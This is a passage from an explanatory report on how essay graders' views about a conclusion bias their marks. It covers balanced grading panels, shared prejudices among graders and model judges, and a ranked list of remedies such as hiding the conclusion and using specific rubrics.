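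Adding graders at random does not have this effect. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 75 per cent of philosophers thought that capital punishment was impermissible and 18 per cent thought it permissible. If the rest were unbiased, the expected gap would be about 4.6 marks (8 × 0.75 − 8 × 0.18) with either one randomly chosen grader or ten. The result from a larger panel depends less on which graders are picked, so it reflects the department's average bias more reliably. A random pair would include one grader from each side only 27 per cent of the time, and in 56 per cent of pairs both graders would oppose capital punishment.

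The department therefore has to choose the panel deliberately, and even then the bias may not cancel out. If supporters favoured their own side by only four marks, a balanced pair would leave a gap of two. Averaging also doesn't help if one grader stops distinguishing good essays from bad. Suppose a supporter gives a strong essay 75 and a weak one 55, while an opponent gives both 55. The averages are 65 and 55, so the strong essay loses ten marks and the weak one loses none.

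For some conclusions, a balanced panel is impractical. Only 2 per cent of philosophers in the survey thought that some particles are conscious, so a department of 30 would probably have nobody who agreed. It could invite an outside examiner, or use graders who are undecided.

Shared beliefs are a harder problem, because graders who disagree about a conclusion may still share a prejudice about how to argue for it. A theist and an atheist might both think that essays should not appeal to religious experience. Or both might mark down a view simply because it is unpopular, as Ana and Ben did in the invented example where theism still lost two marks after averaging. The department could then mistake the graders' agreement for fairness. A panel of model judges carries the same risk, even if the models come from different companies.

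When graders disagree, discussion has an advantage over averaging their marks, because one grader may point out a step that another missed. But it can also put pressure on whoever is outnumbered. The LMCA raters reduced this risk by scoring alone first and keeping their original scores. A department that does the same can check whether discussion usually moves marks towards the majority's view of the conclusion.

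### Which remedies to try first

This order takes account of cost and of how directly each remedy addresses the penalty, as well as the evidence.

1. **Hide the conclusion for marks that do not depend on it.** Graders cannot penalise a conclusion they don't know. The logic is strong, but there is little evidence on how well it works in practice and apparently none from philosophy essays.
2. **Replace vague criteria with specific ones.** The evidence is moderate for racial bias, from one large experiment with a confounded order, and indirect for conclusions. LMCA shows that a detailed rubric can produce close agreement on philosophical arguments, at a high cost in time.
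3. **Ask graders to consider the opposite.** One small experiment supports this for evidence on social issues, and asking the question takes only a few seconds per essay. The results for reasoning tasks are mixed.
4. **Pair a supporter with an opponent, and collect their marks before they talk.** The arithmetic is certain if their biases are equal and opposite. The direct evidence that opponents can agree on an argument's strength is one critique in LMCA.
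5. **Make the mark follow from written reasons.** Two studies found less belief bias in written justifications than in ratings. They did not test marks calculated from those justifications.
6. **Rank essays for the same conclusion side by side.** The evidence is weak and comes from syllogisms, and the method cannot compare essays with different conclusions.
7. **Train a model judge on balanced expert ratings.** There is good early evidence that training improves agreement with experts, but none that it reduces a conclusion penalty. Activation steering has reduced belief bias directly, but only on syllogisms.
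8. **Teach graders the relevant logic in detail.** This has reduced belief bias on syllogisms in some experiments and failed in others, and the reduction may reflect only a change in response bias.
9. **Tell graders to ignore the conclusion.** This costs nothing, but it should never be the only remedy. Simple instructions have often failed with people, and similar prompts did not remove the bias in model judges.
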